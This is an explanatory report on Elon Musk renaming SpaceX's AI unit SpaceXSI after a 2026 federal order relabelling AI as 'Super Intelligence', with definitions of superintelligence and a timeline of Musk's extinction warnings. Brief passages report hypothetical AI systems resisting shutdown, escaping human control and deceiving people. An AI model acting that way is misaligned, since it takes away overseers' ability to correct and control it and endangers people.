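# Elon Musk's SpaceXSI rename and his warnings about superintelligence

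## How xAI became SpaceXAI and was to become SpaceXSI

On 4 October 2026, Elon Musk announced that the artificial intelligence unit of SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company he runs, would be renamed SpaceXSI. SI stands for "Super Intelligence", a term that President Donald Trump had ordered federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence" five days earlier. The unit had been called SpaceXAI for a few months. Before that it was xAI, which Musk founded as a separate company in 2023.

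Musk gave his company a name that appears to refer to superintelligence, even though he has warned since 2014 that superintelligence could end humanity. He repeated the warning under oath in April 2026. Superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Philosophers and AI researchers call a danger on that scale an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Whether the name reveals anything about Musk's beliefs depends partly on what "SI" means, why he builds AI, and what he stands to gain from the label. It also depends on how much any name can show about the person who chose it.

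People arguing about Musk and AI also often use the terms "AGI" and "frontier model." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as a person. Superintelligence would be far more capable than that. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time.

### Musk, xAI and Grok

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and later broke with it. He returned to the field with xAI, a competitor to OpenAI. GrowthTalent, a careers site and not a strong authority, gives 9 March 2023 as xAI's founding date and X.AI Corp. as its earlier name.

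The company's main product is Grok, a chatbot that has kept its name through every change of company name so far. The language models that produce its answers are also called Grok. SpaceXAI's web page *Understand the Universe*, still online in early September 2026, described Grok as an "AI companion" for answering a wide range of questions, with live search, image generation and trend analysis. The company trains its models at Colossus, a supercomputing facility in South Memphis, Tennessee. On the same page, it announced a plan to equip Colossus with a million GPUs, the specialised chips that do most of the computing in AI.

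### From xAI to SpaceXAI

SpaceX announced on 2 February 2026 that it had bought xAI. The purchase put Grok, the satellite internet service Starlink and the social network X under one owner, Fortune (2026) reported. X was part of the deal because xAI had acquired it in 2025. The combined business was reportedly worth $1.25 trillion, according to Scientific American.

Musk's stated reason for combining SpaceX and xAI was electricity. Data centres on the ground need a great deal of power and cooling, and he argued that solar-powered satellites could take over the work. "In the long term, space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale," he wrote on SpaceX's website that Monday. Before the deal, SpaceX had already applied to the Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator for satellite communications, to launch a million satellites as an orbital data centre.

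Reports disagree about whether xAI became SpaceXAI in April, May or July 2026, and each date has some support.

The evidence that the name SpaceXAI was used in April concerns a deal with Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools that SpaceX later bought. In its note on the completed purchase, Cursor traced the process back to April, "when we announced our partnership with SpaceXAI". But Cursor wrote this in retrospect, and companies often refer to a partner by its current name. An article on Glitchwire, a small technology site, is slightly better evidence because it dates from the week in May when Musk announced the new name, and it already described the April deal as referring to the AI division as SpaceXAI. The name was probably used in April, but the evidence is secondhand because neither source reproduces the wording of the April announcement.

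The evidence for May is much firmer. On Wednesday 6 May Musk announced that xAI would cease to exist as a standalone company and that its products would come under the SpaceXAI brand, according to Tesla North's *Elon Musk Merges xAI Into SpaceX to Create New ‘SpaceXAI’ Brand* (2026). The news came with an agreement to give Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, access to the Colossus 1 supercomputer. Glitchwire noted that the announcement of that agreement on xAI's own website used the SpaceXAI name. The US Patent and Trademark Office also lists an application for the mark SPACEXAI filed on 6 May (USPTO, 2026).

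The company mostly completed the change to SpaceXAI in July. Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* reported that the xAI website was showing the new name and logo. Official filings did not yet reflect the change, even though SpaceX had sold shares to the public the month before. Sources that date the change to July, such as TechSpot's *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will become SpaceXSI* (2026), are referring to this step.

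The sources disagree mostly about which event counts as the change to SpaceXAI. Musk announced the name on 6 May 2026, the company was using it in public that week, and it formally adopted the name in July. On 1 August the trademark application was still waiting for an examiner. Two months later Musk announced the next name, SpaceXSI.

### The posts of 4 October 2026

Trump had been pressing for the change in terminology since September. He told the United Nations General Assembly that "super" was a "much more accurate term" than "artificial", which in his view made the technology sound fake. On 29 September he signed the order to federal agencies, along with a voluntary accord with AI companies. A press photograph from that day shows Musk next to him outside the West Wing.

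The following Sunday, 4 October, Musk began using the term on X. *Why SpaceXAI Is Rebranding As SpaceXSI* (Frank, 2026) reproduced his first post in full. Its three lines read "No more AI", "SI" and "It's better", and it does not mention a company name.

Musk announced the new name in reply to a user on X who had asked about the possibility of renaming SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI. He wrote, "Yes, we will make that change." Reuters reported the same day, in *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026), that he gave no timetable or further information. SpaceXAI did not immediately respond to its request for comment.

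Musk posted on the theme at least twice more that day. In one post he wrote "SpaceX is a super intelligence company", which extends the label from the AI unit to the whole business. In another he joked about "SI slopcore", linking the new initials with "slop", internet slang for low-grade material made by AI.

There is less evidence of planning behind SpaceXSI than behind SpaceXAI. When Musk announced SpaceXAI in May, the trademark application went in on the same day and a major business partnership launched under the name. SpaceXSI began as a stranger's suggestion, which Musk accepted in six words. A chief executive who controls a company can make a serious decision that briefly, but the name is weak evidence of a worked-out position on superintelligence. Few posts about the rename are available, and one of them is a joke.

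Reuters, Frank and TechSpot all presented the rename as following President Trump's push, and the timing makes that hard to doubt. Trump promoted the phrase in September, and Musk adopted it five days after standing beside him at the White House. Still, it was the reporters who drew that link. The only reason Musk gave in his first post was that SI is "better", and he did not say better for what. He may have been doing the president a favour, or he may have liked the sound of it.

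### How far the change had gone by December 2026

By early December the company had started using the name SpaceXSI in recruitment, but there is no known announcement that it had completed the change.

The company's X account still had the old name on the day of Musk's posts, and TechSpot found both the account and the website unchanged the next day, 5 October. TechSpot was sceptical that the change would happen, noting that Musk has announced other things that never came about, such as his cage fight with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. But the previous rename took about two months to get from Musk's announcement to the company's website, and at the same pace SpaceXSI would not appear there until around the start of December. It is unclear whether the site or the account has changed since 5 October, or whether SpaceX has used the new name in any official filing.

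Older names were still in use outside the company. On 1 December New Mexico sued Musk over claims that Grok had made sexual images of real children in the state. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) listed the other defendants as xAI, X and SpaceX, and the site filed the story in a section headed SpaceXAI. This suggests, though only weakly, that two months after Musk's reply the new name had replaced neither xAI nor SpaceXAI. A lawsuit has to name legal entities, which can keep an old name long after the brand changes, and a news site's editors choose headings they think readers will recognise.

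The best evidence that the company acted on Musk's reply is in its job ads. By 15 October, eleven days after the posts, SpaceXSI's *Software Engineer*, an ad for the team behind Grok's voice model, used the new name throughout. A 27 October copy of a second ad, SpaceXSI's *Member of Technical Staff*, for the team that runs the Grok chat site, has the same text. Both use the name in the opening pitch and in the formal wording at the end, which describes the pay and benefits "at SpaceXSI" and identifies SpaceXSI as the equal opportunity employer.

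The job board that carried these copies marks both ads as more than six months old. If that is right, they were first posted before Musk had announced even the name SpaceXAI, and someone at the company later edited the live listings to add the new name. The ad for the chat team opens with a reference to Super Intelligence, but a few lines later the company still asks for "passion for AI" and tells applicants they need no "prior AI experience". The job board still lists the employer as X.ai.

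The products in the ads have kept their names. The company lists Grok Bot, Grok Build, Grok Imagine, Grok Voice and X as parts of what it now calls its "full Super Intelligence stack", which also includes the Colossus supercomputers and the Grok models.

In both job ads, the first line about the AI unit is "SpaceXSI is building Super Intelligence to help humanity understand the universe." "Super Intelligence," written as two capitalized words, is Trump's label. The line could mean only that the company has renamed what it was already making in September, or it could mean that the company intends to build what Musk has been warning about for twelve years.

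## What "superintelligence" means to Bostrom, to Musk and in the federal order

The job ads for SpaceXSI don't make clear what the company means by "Super Intelligence", a term with several meanings. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "superintelligence" its usual technical meaning in 2014. Musk has his own definition, with two thresholds far apart. Trump's order of 29 September 2026 applied the two-word form to everything that federal law calls artificial intelligence, including many spam filters.

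### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is about how machines might become more intelligent than people and what could happen next. He tentatively defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". In a 1998 paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, he had compared it with "the best human brains" and listed scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the relevant fields.

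The definition requires both a large margin and great breadth. A machine slightly better at chemistry than a good chemist has neither. Bostrom's example of a system without breadth was Deep Fritz, a chess program that could beat the best human players but do nothing else.

Under Bostrom's definition, the intellect could run on one computer, a network of computers or even living tissue, and it need not be conscious. The definition does not include danger. Bostrom argued separately that superintelligence could be dangerous because a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and for most goals it would help to gather resources and stop people from switching the system off. His book made the word widely known as the name of a possible threat, and Musk recommended the book to his followers the summer it came out.

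Bostrom also described three forms a superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and far better. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose joint performance, across many general fields, far exceeds that of any existing thinking system. The collective form has become more relevant since companies began running thousands of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

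### Musk's two thresholds

Musk usually speaks of "digital superintelligence". In June 2025, at an event run by the startup investor Y Combinator, he defined it as "smarter than any human at anything". He has also described a much higher threshold. In a post on X in March 2024, and again at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said AI would first become smarter than any single person and then, some years later, smarter than all people together.

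"Smarter than any human at anything" is stricter than Bostrom's definition in one way and looser in another. Taken literally, it allows no exceptions, so a machine that surpassed everyone in every field except comedy would fail, whereas Bostrom's "virtually all" allows for such a gap. But Musk doesn't require a large margin, so a machine slightly better than the top specialist in every field would meet his definition and not Bostrom's. Musk was speaking off the cuff and may have meant something looser, such as a machine with more general intelligence than the cleverest person alive, even if it had a few weak spots.

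The higher threshold is harder to define, since nobody knows how to add up intelligence. One option is to compare a machine's abilities with what humanity can do when people divide up the work and use their laboratories, firms and governments. This standard is very demanding, because a machine could greatly exceed every individual in nearly every field, and so meet Bostrom's definition, while still achieving less than eight billion people do together.

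Superintelligence can also be defined by how much thinking machines do compared with people. Musk has sometimes talked this way, for instance when he predicted that biological intelligence would shrink to less than one per cent of the total. By that measure, a vast number of ordinary machines could count as superintelligence because together they did more thinking than people.

The difference between the two thresholds matters for his warnings. People could still rely on their numbers and institutions against a machine that was only smarter than any one person. If a machine could outthink all of humanity working together, they would have no obvious way to control it and would depend on it to treat them well.

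### What the September order covers

Before signing the order, Trump let his followers on Truth Social, his social network, vote on a new name for AI. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and that the order mentions no other consultation. Trump had also floated "supreme", according to *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* (Schwartz, 2026). He signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), a week after his speech to the United Nations.

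The September order's main reason for the name change is that the technology's capabilities "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first spoke of artificial intelligence. According to the order, the leading systems do more than "imitate or automate" parts of human thinking. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the passage at length.

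The older term comes from a 1955 proposal by the computer scientist John McCarthy for a research workshop at Dartmouth College. Bostrom and Musk compare machines with people, while the order therefore compares today's systems with what people expected seventy years ago, a standard that a program can far exceed and still be worse than a competent accountant at accounting.

Trump's spoken objection, that "artificial" sounds fake, depends on one sense of the word. "Artificial" can also mean made by people, as it does in McCarthy's phrase. Artificial light, for example, is real light. The writer David Litt makes the opposite complaint in *Why Trump’s Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters* (2026), arguing that the language around AI already puts far too much weight on intelligence and far too little on artifice.

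The order defines Super Intelligence as the technologies and systems that US law already calls artificial intelligence under 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). That provision comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, enacted on 1 January 2021 according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. It covers machine-based systems that serve objectives set by people and can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". It describes these systems as taking in information about their surroundings, turning it into a model by automated analysis, and using the model to work out options. Congress set no minimum level of ability. A wide definition makes sense for the Act, which was meant to coordinate federal research on AI.

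The order applies only to the executive branch. Agencies must use the new term in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents "to the maximum extent permitted by law", while existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old wording. The law firm Wiley Rein described these limits in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) and stressed that the order does not change the scope of federal law. The order does not bind private companies, so Musk was free to keep the name SpaceXAI.

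### How far agencies and companies have adopted the term

The government quickly began using the label. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary standards for AI, posted a notice that it was updating its communications to include the new term. On 4 October, the day of Musk's posts, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported on a new body under the Director of National Intelligence whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" the enemy.

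Two months later, Giella found that officials were mostly complying, but that agency websites used both terms side by side. The State Department describes Pax Silica, its programme to strengthen the AI supply chain, as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", but uses "AI" four times further down the page. The Department of Energy announced research awards to advance Super Intelligence, but half of the 12 projects it listed from its Office of Science have "AI" in their titles. Some of this is probably inertia, because a project that already has an acronym is awkward to rename.

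Companies have been more selective. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, reported that some executives kept saying "AI" at the White House event where Trump signed the order. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, corrected himself after a slip, and Musk caught himself and switched to "SI". Some company representatives told Lawler that they planned to use "SI" with the president and the federal government, while others doubted that it would catch on elsewhere. Musk has gone further by putting it in a company's name.

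### The missing statutory definition

The borrowed definition was supposed to be temporary. Trump gave Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, 60 days to propose a statutory one, until about 28 November 2026. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the proposal had to cover a federal definition of Super Intelligence, possible changes to references to AI in existing statutes, and any further executive action.

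No public draft is known. Kratsios may have sent one to the White House without publishing it, since the order calls only for submission, not publication. Giella's article of 6 December, eight days after the deadline, still gave the borrowed definition as the one in the order.

Wiley Rein expected the proposal to build on a speech that Kratsios gave to the UN Security Council on 23 September. According to the firm's summary, he talked about economic growth, scientific discovery and national competitiveness, and argued against new international bodies that could hold back innovation. The summary doesn't mention any level of ability that a system would need to count as Super Intelligence. Kratsios could keep the wide definition, which would leave the term as another word for AI, or he could require a high level of ability, in which case agencies will have spent the autumn applying the label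 to many systems that don't qualify.

### A spam filter, Grok and the Navier–Stokes agents

Whether a real system counts as superintelligent depends heavily on the definition. The table applies each definition to a simple email filter, Musk's chatbot and the group of AI agents that solved a famous mathematical problem in September 2026.

| System | SI under the September order | Bostrom's superintelligence | Smarter than any human at anything | Smarter than all humans together |
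|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter that learns from examples | Yes | No | No | No |
| Grok in late 2026 | Yes | No | Probably not | No |
| Navier–Stokes agents | Yes | Not on this evidence | On one problem | On one problem, arguably |

A common type of spam filter counts words. Suppose that half of all incoming messages are junk, and that "lottery" appears in 5% of junk messages but only 0.1% of ordinary ones. A message containing the word is then 50 times as likely to be junk as not, a probability of about 98%. The filter combines the evidence from many words and moves a message to the junk folder if the total passes a set limit.

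This simple arithmetic meets the statute's definition. People set the objective, the filter predicts whether a message is junk and decides where to put it, and the decision changes a virtual environment, the inbox. The filter also builds its model automatically from past messages. A filter that only checks a fixed list of banned words might fall outside the definition, because it has no such model. Filters that learn have been common since the early 2000s, so the order's definition of Super Intelligence covers software that offices have used for more than twenty years.

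The same filter would not count as a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. It sorts mail faster than any person could, but it is even narrower than Deep Fritz, and a careful reader can spot fraudulent messages that it misses. It also falls short of both of Musk's thresholds for the same reasons.

Grok is a closer case. It is clearly SI under the order, and it has much of the breadth that Bostrom required, since it will attempt a question on almost any subject, but its performance falls short. When Musk launched Grok 4 in July 2025, he said that it was better than PhD level in every subject, but also that it sometimes lacked common sense and had not yet discovered new physics. His statements about its limits are more credible than his praise because he had an interest in promoting the product.

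Those remarks are old for this field, and newer versions of Grok have come out since. But in January 2026 Musk still described AI smarter than any human as something yet to come. In October his company was advertising for software engineers to work on Grok's voice model. A system better than any human at anything could do that job better than the people hired for it. A company might still want people to direct and check such a system, so the ads don't prove that Grok falls short. Someone who measures intelligence by breadth of knowledge could also say that Grok already beats any single person. Under Musk's own wording, though, Grok doesn't qualify if anyone can do even one thing better, and there are probably many such things.

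This affects how to interpret the company's new name. The phrase "full Super Intelligence stack" in its job ads is accurate if it refers to the federal label, but it would be false, or at least very premature, as a claim about superintelligence.

The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem have the best claim of the three. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long asked whether a smooth flow can break down and reach infinite speed. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its million-dollar prize problems in 2000. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents found an answer in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that a flow can break down under a smooth outside force.

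On that one problem, the agents did what no mathematician had done and what the whole profession had failed to do in decades of trying, so they arguably passed both of Musk's thresholds. But the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people deserve part of the credit, and the case that the agents passed the higher threshold is weaker.

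Either way, Musk's words were "at anything", and one proof is weak evidence of ability in other fields. Mathematics suits machines unusually well because a computer can check a finished proof, so agents can try a huge number of approaches and find out which works. No comparable check exists for general wisdom or social skill, two of the abilities Bostrom named in 1998.

The agents resemble Bostrom's collective superintelligence, in which many minds together achieve more than any one of them could, but he required that kind of performance across many general fields. Musk's thresholds are also hard to apply to the agents, because he has not made clear whether the "AI" that must beat all humans is one model, one company's agents or every AI system in the world.

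### Two opposite effects of the label

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, six days before the order, but it has not become law. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) says the bill targets AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity. The ban would be permanent, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

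The first half of that definition is close to Bostrom's but omits the word "greatly". The second half is about power rather than intellect. A program that could only design viruses would count if one of them could kill everybody, even though Bostrom would have put it in the same class as Deep Fritz.

Sanders and Casar would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. A system can deceive people even if it is much less intelligent than they are. In November, the magazine Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. So Sanders and Casar have also applied the word to existing technology, although only to the dangerous kinds, while Trump has applied it to all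 of it.

The new label could weaken a bill like this by making the bill's key term less clear. Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) raised this objection on the day the bill came out, noting that the term already described hypothetical machines with abilities beyond those of people. If Congress passed both the ban and a wide definition of Super Intelligence, federal law would forbid superintelligence while allowing something called Super Intelligence. The State Department would have to help negotiate an international ban on superintelligence while its website promoted Super Intelligence.

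The terms differ in writing only by a space and two capital letters, and they sound the same in speech. Trump told the United Nations, "whoever wins SI, whoever wins superintelligence wins". Giella explained the distinction correctly, but elsewhere in the same article she described the order as replacing AI with "superintelligence", as did the summary above Dickey's legal analysis. People who hear "SI" mostly in connection with government websites and chatbots could easily assume that a warning about superintelligence is about chatbots.

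People who warn about superintelligence can guard against this by stating how capable a system they mean. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, did so when he recently warned about losing control of AI, describing superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field".

The confusion could also make ordinary products sound dangerous. The White House has launched a Super Intelligence competition for children, which would alarm anyone who knew the word only from Bostrom. Trump came close to mixing the two meanings on 4 December, when he praised the technology as "super", then said that it might sometimes be "too super" and called for a little care. Lawler saw the label as an attempt to suggest the promise of AI without its bad associations. The word is an odd choice for that purpose because Musk and others have spent years connecting superintelligence with human extinction.

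The label seems more likely to blur the meaning of "superintelligence" than to alarm people. Agencies will attach it to harmless things every day, and people usually learn what a word means from how others use it. Only readers who already know the older meaning would be alarmed. But either effect depends on the label catching on, and so far it has not. In a YouGov poll from the week of the order, 53% of respondents thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

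Two prominent Democrats have refused to adopt it, for different reasons. Governor Gavin Newsom of California issued a counter-order telling state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence" regardless of "any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". According to *Gavin Newsom desafía a Trump* (Carrasco, 2026), his reason was that a new name neither reduces the risks of AI nor improves its regulation. That is true, but it doesn't address the worry about blurring, which is that a name could make regulation worse.

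Representative Ted Lieu, also of California, came closer to that worry. On 1 December he guaranteed that from next year Congress would not say "SI" unless it meant a frontier language model that had reached, or was close to, "the high bar of super intelligence". Lieu is the new chair of the House Democratic caucus and wants the government to be able to shut down frontier AI, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported. He cannot bind Congress, but he can influence how his party talks and drafts bills. His rule would restore most of the older meaning, although AI companies could claim that their best models are close to superintelligence.

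Some people in the industry see no conflict between the old and new uses. Guy Zidkia, who runs the company mylo AI, gave Giella a definition of superintelligence very like Bostrom's, then welcomed the new terminology as a recognition of where the technology is heading. His position is coherent, but it treats the label as a forecast, and in the order the label covers systems, such as spam filters, that will not develop into superintelligence.

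### Experiments on what AI is called

Psychologists have tested whether the name of a system changes what people think of it. In *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"* (2022), Langer, Hunsicker, Feldkamp and colleagues ran two experiments, with 397 and 622 participants. They described automated decision-making systems to laypeople using different terms, including "algorithm", "artificial intelligence" and "computer program". The term affected how people saw a system's properties, such as its complexity, and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it. The researchers concluded that organisations could choose their terms to influence opinion.

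In experiments reported in *Adverse Impacts of Revealing the Presence of "Artificial Intelligence (AI)" Technology*, Cicek, Gursoy and Lu (2024) surveyed more than 1,000 adults in the United States about products and services. Some read descriptions that mentioned artificial intelligence, and others read descriptions that referred more generally to new technology. People who saw the words "artificial intelligence" were less willing to buy. The researchers traced this to lower emotional trust and found a larger effect for products that people considered risky.

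Neither team tested "super intelligence", and the YouGov poll asked which term people thought was better, not how a term changes their judgement. Cicek and colleagues' results could support either prediction about the new label. A fresh term could help for a while if people distrust "AI" because of bad experiences with products sold under that name, but "Super Intelligence" would probably make things worse if they distrust "AI" because it suggests a machine they can't control.

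## What Musk warned of between 2014 and 2026

Musk was using the word "superintelligence" for a danger twelve years before Trump made "Super Intelligence" a government label. He has made four separate claims, about how bad the outcome could be, how likely it is, when superintelligence will arrive and what governments should do about it. People who quote him usually treat these as one long warning, but he could change his mind about one and keep the others, and to some extent he has.

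The table lists his main public statements up to early December 2026. A dash means he apparently made no such claim or request on that occasion.

| Date | Occasion | Claim | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | Posts on Twitter, now X | AI is "potentially more dangerous than nukes" | "Super careful" handling |
| October 2014 | Talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | Probably "our biggest existential threat" | National or international oversight |
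| November 2014 | Online comment, soon deleted | Serious danger within five years, ten at most | – |
| January 2015 | Gift to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk | – | $10 million for safety research |
| July 2017 | Meeting of US state governors | Risk to the existence of civilisation | A regulator, before any disaster |
| March 2018 | South by Southwest festival, Texas | "Far more dangerous than nukes" | A public body to oversee AI |
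| September 2018 | Joe Rogan's podcast | AI will end up outside human control | None; he had given up persuading people |
| July 2020 | New York Times interview | AI vastly smarter than people within five years | – |
| March 2023 | Open letter | Labs are racing to build systems nobody can control | A six-month pause |
| July 2023 | Launch of xAI | Superintelligence in five or six years | A pause, if it were realistic |
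| September 2023 | US Senate forum | Low but real chance that AI kills everyone | A government "referee" |
| March 2024 | Abundance Summit, a business conference, and a post on X | 10 to 20% chance that AI ends humanity; AI smarter than all people together by 2029 | – |
| August 2024 | Post on X | AI is a potential risk to the public | SB 1047, a California AI safety bill |
| October 2024 | Investment summit in Riyadh | 10 to 20% chance that AI "goes bad" | Close attention |
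| February and March 2025 | Podcasts of Joe Rogan and Senator Ted Cruz | 20%, then 10 to 20%, chance of annihilation | – |
| July 2025 | Launch of Grok 4 | AI will most likely be good for humanity | – |
| January 2026 | World Economic Forum, Davos | AI smarter than all people together around 2030 | – |
| April 2026 | Testimony against OpenAI | AI "could kill us all" | – |
| July 2026 | Interview with The Economist | Risk is "not zero"; AI smarter than all people together around 2031 | Testing by rival companies, government as a last resort |
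| September 2026 | Post on X | "Dario is right" | Slower development |
| October 2026 | Walter Isaacson's podcast | Some chance of an existential threat | None; he cannot stop it |
| December 2026 | Tablet magazine's podcast | Superintelligence could destroy all or nearly all of us | – |

### How bad it could be

In early August 2014, Musk recommended Bostrom's book and compared AI with nuclear weapons. On 3 August he added, in a post that Arena's *The Silicon Man* reproduces, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. Musk thought it increasingly probable that humans were only that.

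The posts describe different disasters. The comparison to nuclear weapons implies that AI could kill people, while the comparison to a boot loader implies that humans could stop mattering once they have created superintelligence. Musk has talked about both extinction and irrelevance ever since, and he has become much calmer about irrelevance.

Musk's account of extinction has barely changed. At MIT in October 2014 he compared AI developers to the man in horror stories who summons a demon, sure that his pentagram and holy water will control it. Twelve years later, Afifi-Sabet (2026) still presented the line as a quote of the day in *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'*. In July 2017 Musk told the governors that car accidents, plane crashes and faulty drugs harm some of the people in a society, while AI could harm society as a whole.

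At South by Southwest in March 2018, he dropped the "potentially" from his comparison with nuclear weapons. He said narrow AI, the kind that does one job, would put people out of work and produce better weapons, but he saw only digital superintelligence as a risk to the species.

He was still making the same distinction at a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023. Edgerton (2023) reported in *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword* that, according to a person in the room, Musk told senators to worry less about self-driving cars than about "deeper AI". He spoke of data centres big enough to see from space, with a level of intelligence that is hard to imagine today. This view was convenient for him because his car company sells driver-assistance software, but he had held it for at least five years.

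Musk testified on 28 April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI over its change from a non-profit to a profit-making company. Roytburg (2026) reported that he told the nine jurors in Oakland, California, that AI "could kill us all", and gave *The Terminator* as an example of a bad outcome and *Star Trek* as a good one. CNN's *Elon Musk testifies in a case that could change the path* (2026) quotes him as saying "could also kill us all", and the "also" suggests that he had just mentioned something good that AI could do. He also said that he had "extreme concerns over AI", and according to SFist he kept returning to the subject until the judge told him the jury had heard enough.

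The oath is only limited evidence that Musk meant what he said, because nobody can show that a prediction like this is a lie. He also had a reason to sound alarmed, since he was arguing that OpenAI had betrayed a mission to benefit humanity. But he had been saying the same thing for more than eleven years, and for most of that time he had no lawsuit to win.

Musk's view of human irrelevance has changed a great deal. In a 2015 conversation with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, he said that, if we were lucky, a superintelligence might keep people as pet Labradors. In July 2026, in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk*, the magazine's editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, reminded him of the remark. "Labradors are pretty happy creatures," he replied. He also said that people were unlikely to be in control in ten years, for the same reason that chimpanzees are not in charge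 of us. He thought it would be vain to imagine that he could control an AI vastly smarter than himself.

He has revised the boot loader remark in the same direction. Since 2014 he has made the same prediction, but he used to dread it. In April 2025 he repeated the remark without the word "hope", saying that humanity increasingly appeared to be a boot loader. On 5 October 2026, the day after he announced the name SpaceXSI, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported that he now thought this could count as success if it meant spreading superintelligence beyond Earth.

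### How likely it is

According to a Rolling Stone profile in November 2017, Musk told staff at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that efforts to make AI safe had perhaps a 5 to 10% chance of success. This is the first figure attributed to him, and it is much more pessimistic than his later estimates. It does not imply a 90% chance of extinction, because an unsafe AI might do limited damage. Outside the Senate forum in 2023, he told reporters that the chance of AI killing everyone was above zero but low.

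His best-known estimate dates from March 2024. At the Abundance Summit, he said he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10 or 20%, "or something like that". *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance that AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) quotes him as saying in Riyadh that October that AI was "most likely going to be great" but had a 10 to 20% chance of going bad. AI could go bad without killing everyone, so the two statements may not express the same belief. In early 2025 he again estimated the chance of annihilation, giving 20% on Rogan's podcast and 10 to 20% on Cruz's.

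Musk rarely says what period these odds cover, which makes them hard to test or compare. The risk they describe is still enormous, since a 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and a 20% chance to 1.6 billion. Someone who accepts these odds can, without contradiction, expect a good outcome and also think that AI is the most dangerous thing anyone is doing.

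In July 2026, Minton Beddoes asked Musk whether he still believed it. He said that the risk was "not zero" and that he had decided to look on the bright side. When she asked again, he talked about the heat death of the universe. She then asked if he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10 to 20% chance of blowing up. He said yes, but asked her to suppose that nothing could be done about it except try to lower the odds.

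In September he joked about the threat from AI at the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles. According to two Turkish reports, TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt* and Topçu's *Elon Musk'tan "yapay zeka" açıklaması* (2026), he said that he did not want to disappoint anyone, but we are all going to die one day anyway.

"Not zero" could mean one in five or one in a million, so it doesn't show that his estimate has fallen. He used almost the same words in Riyadh, straight after saying 10 to 20%. But he now avoids giving a number, even when someone asks twice. SpaceX had sold shares to the public a month before the Economist interview, and the head of a listed company may not want to say there is a one in five chance that its product will end the world. He may also have grown tired of the question.

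### How soon superintelligence will arrive

Musk's early deadlines were vague about what would happen. In a November 2014 comment on Edge, a website for essays on science, he said that something seriously dangerous could happen within five years, or ten at most. The comment soon disappeared. In July 2020 he told the New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. He added that things would get "unstable or weird" then, but would not necessarily go to hell. At the launch of xAI in July 2023 he expected superintelligence in five or six years, which meant 2028 or 2029.

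From 2024 he usually gave separate dates for his two thresholds, an AI smarter than any one person and an AI smarter than all people together. His dates for the first have stayed about a year or two away:

- In March 2024 he expected it in 2025.
- In October 2024 he gave it "the next year or two", so 2025 or 2026.
- In June 2025 he said that it would come that year or, failing that, certainly the next.
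- In January 2026 he expected it by the end of the year, or in 2027 at the latest.

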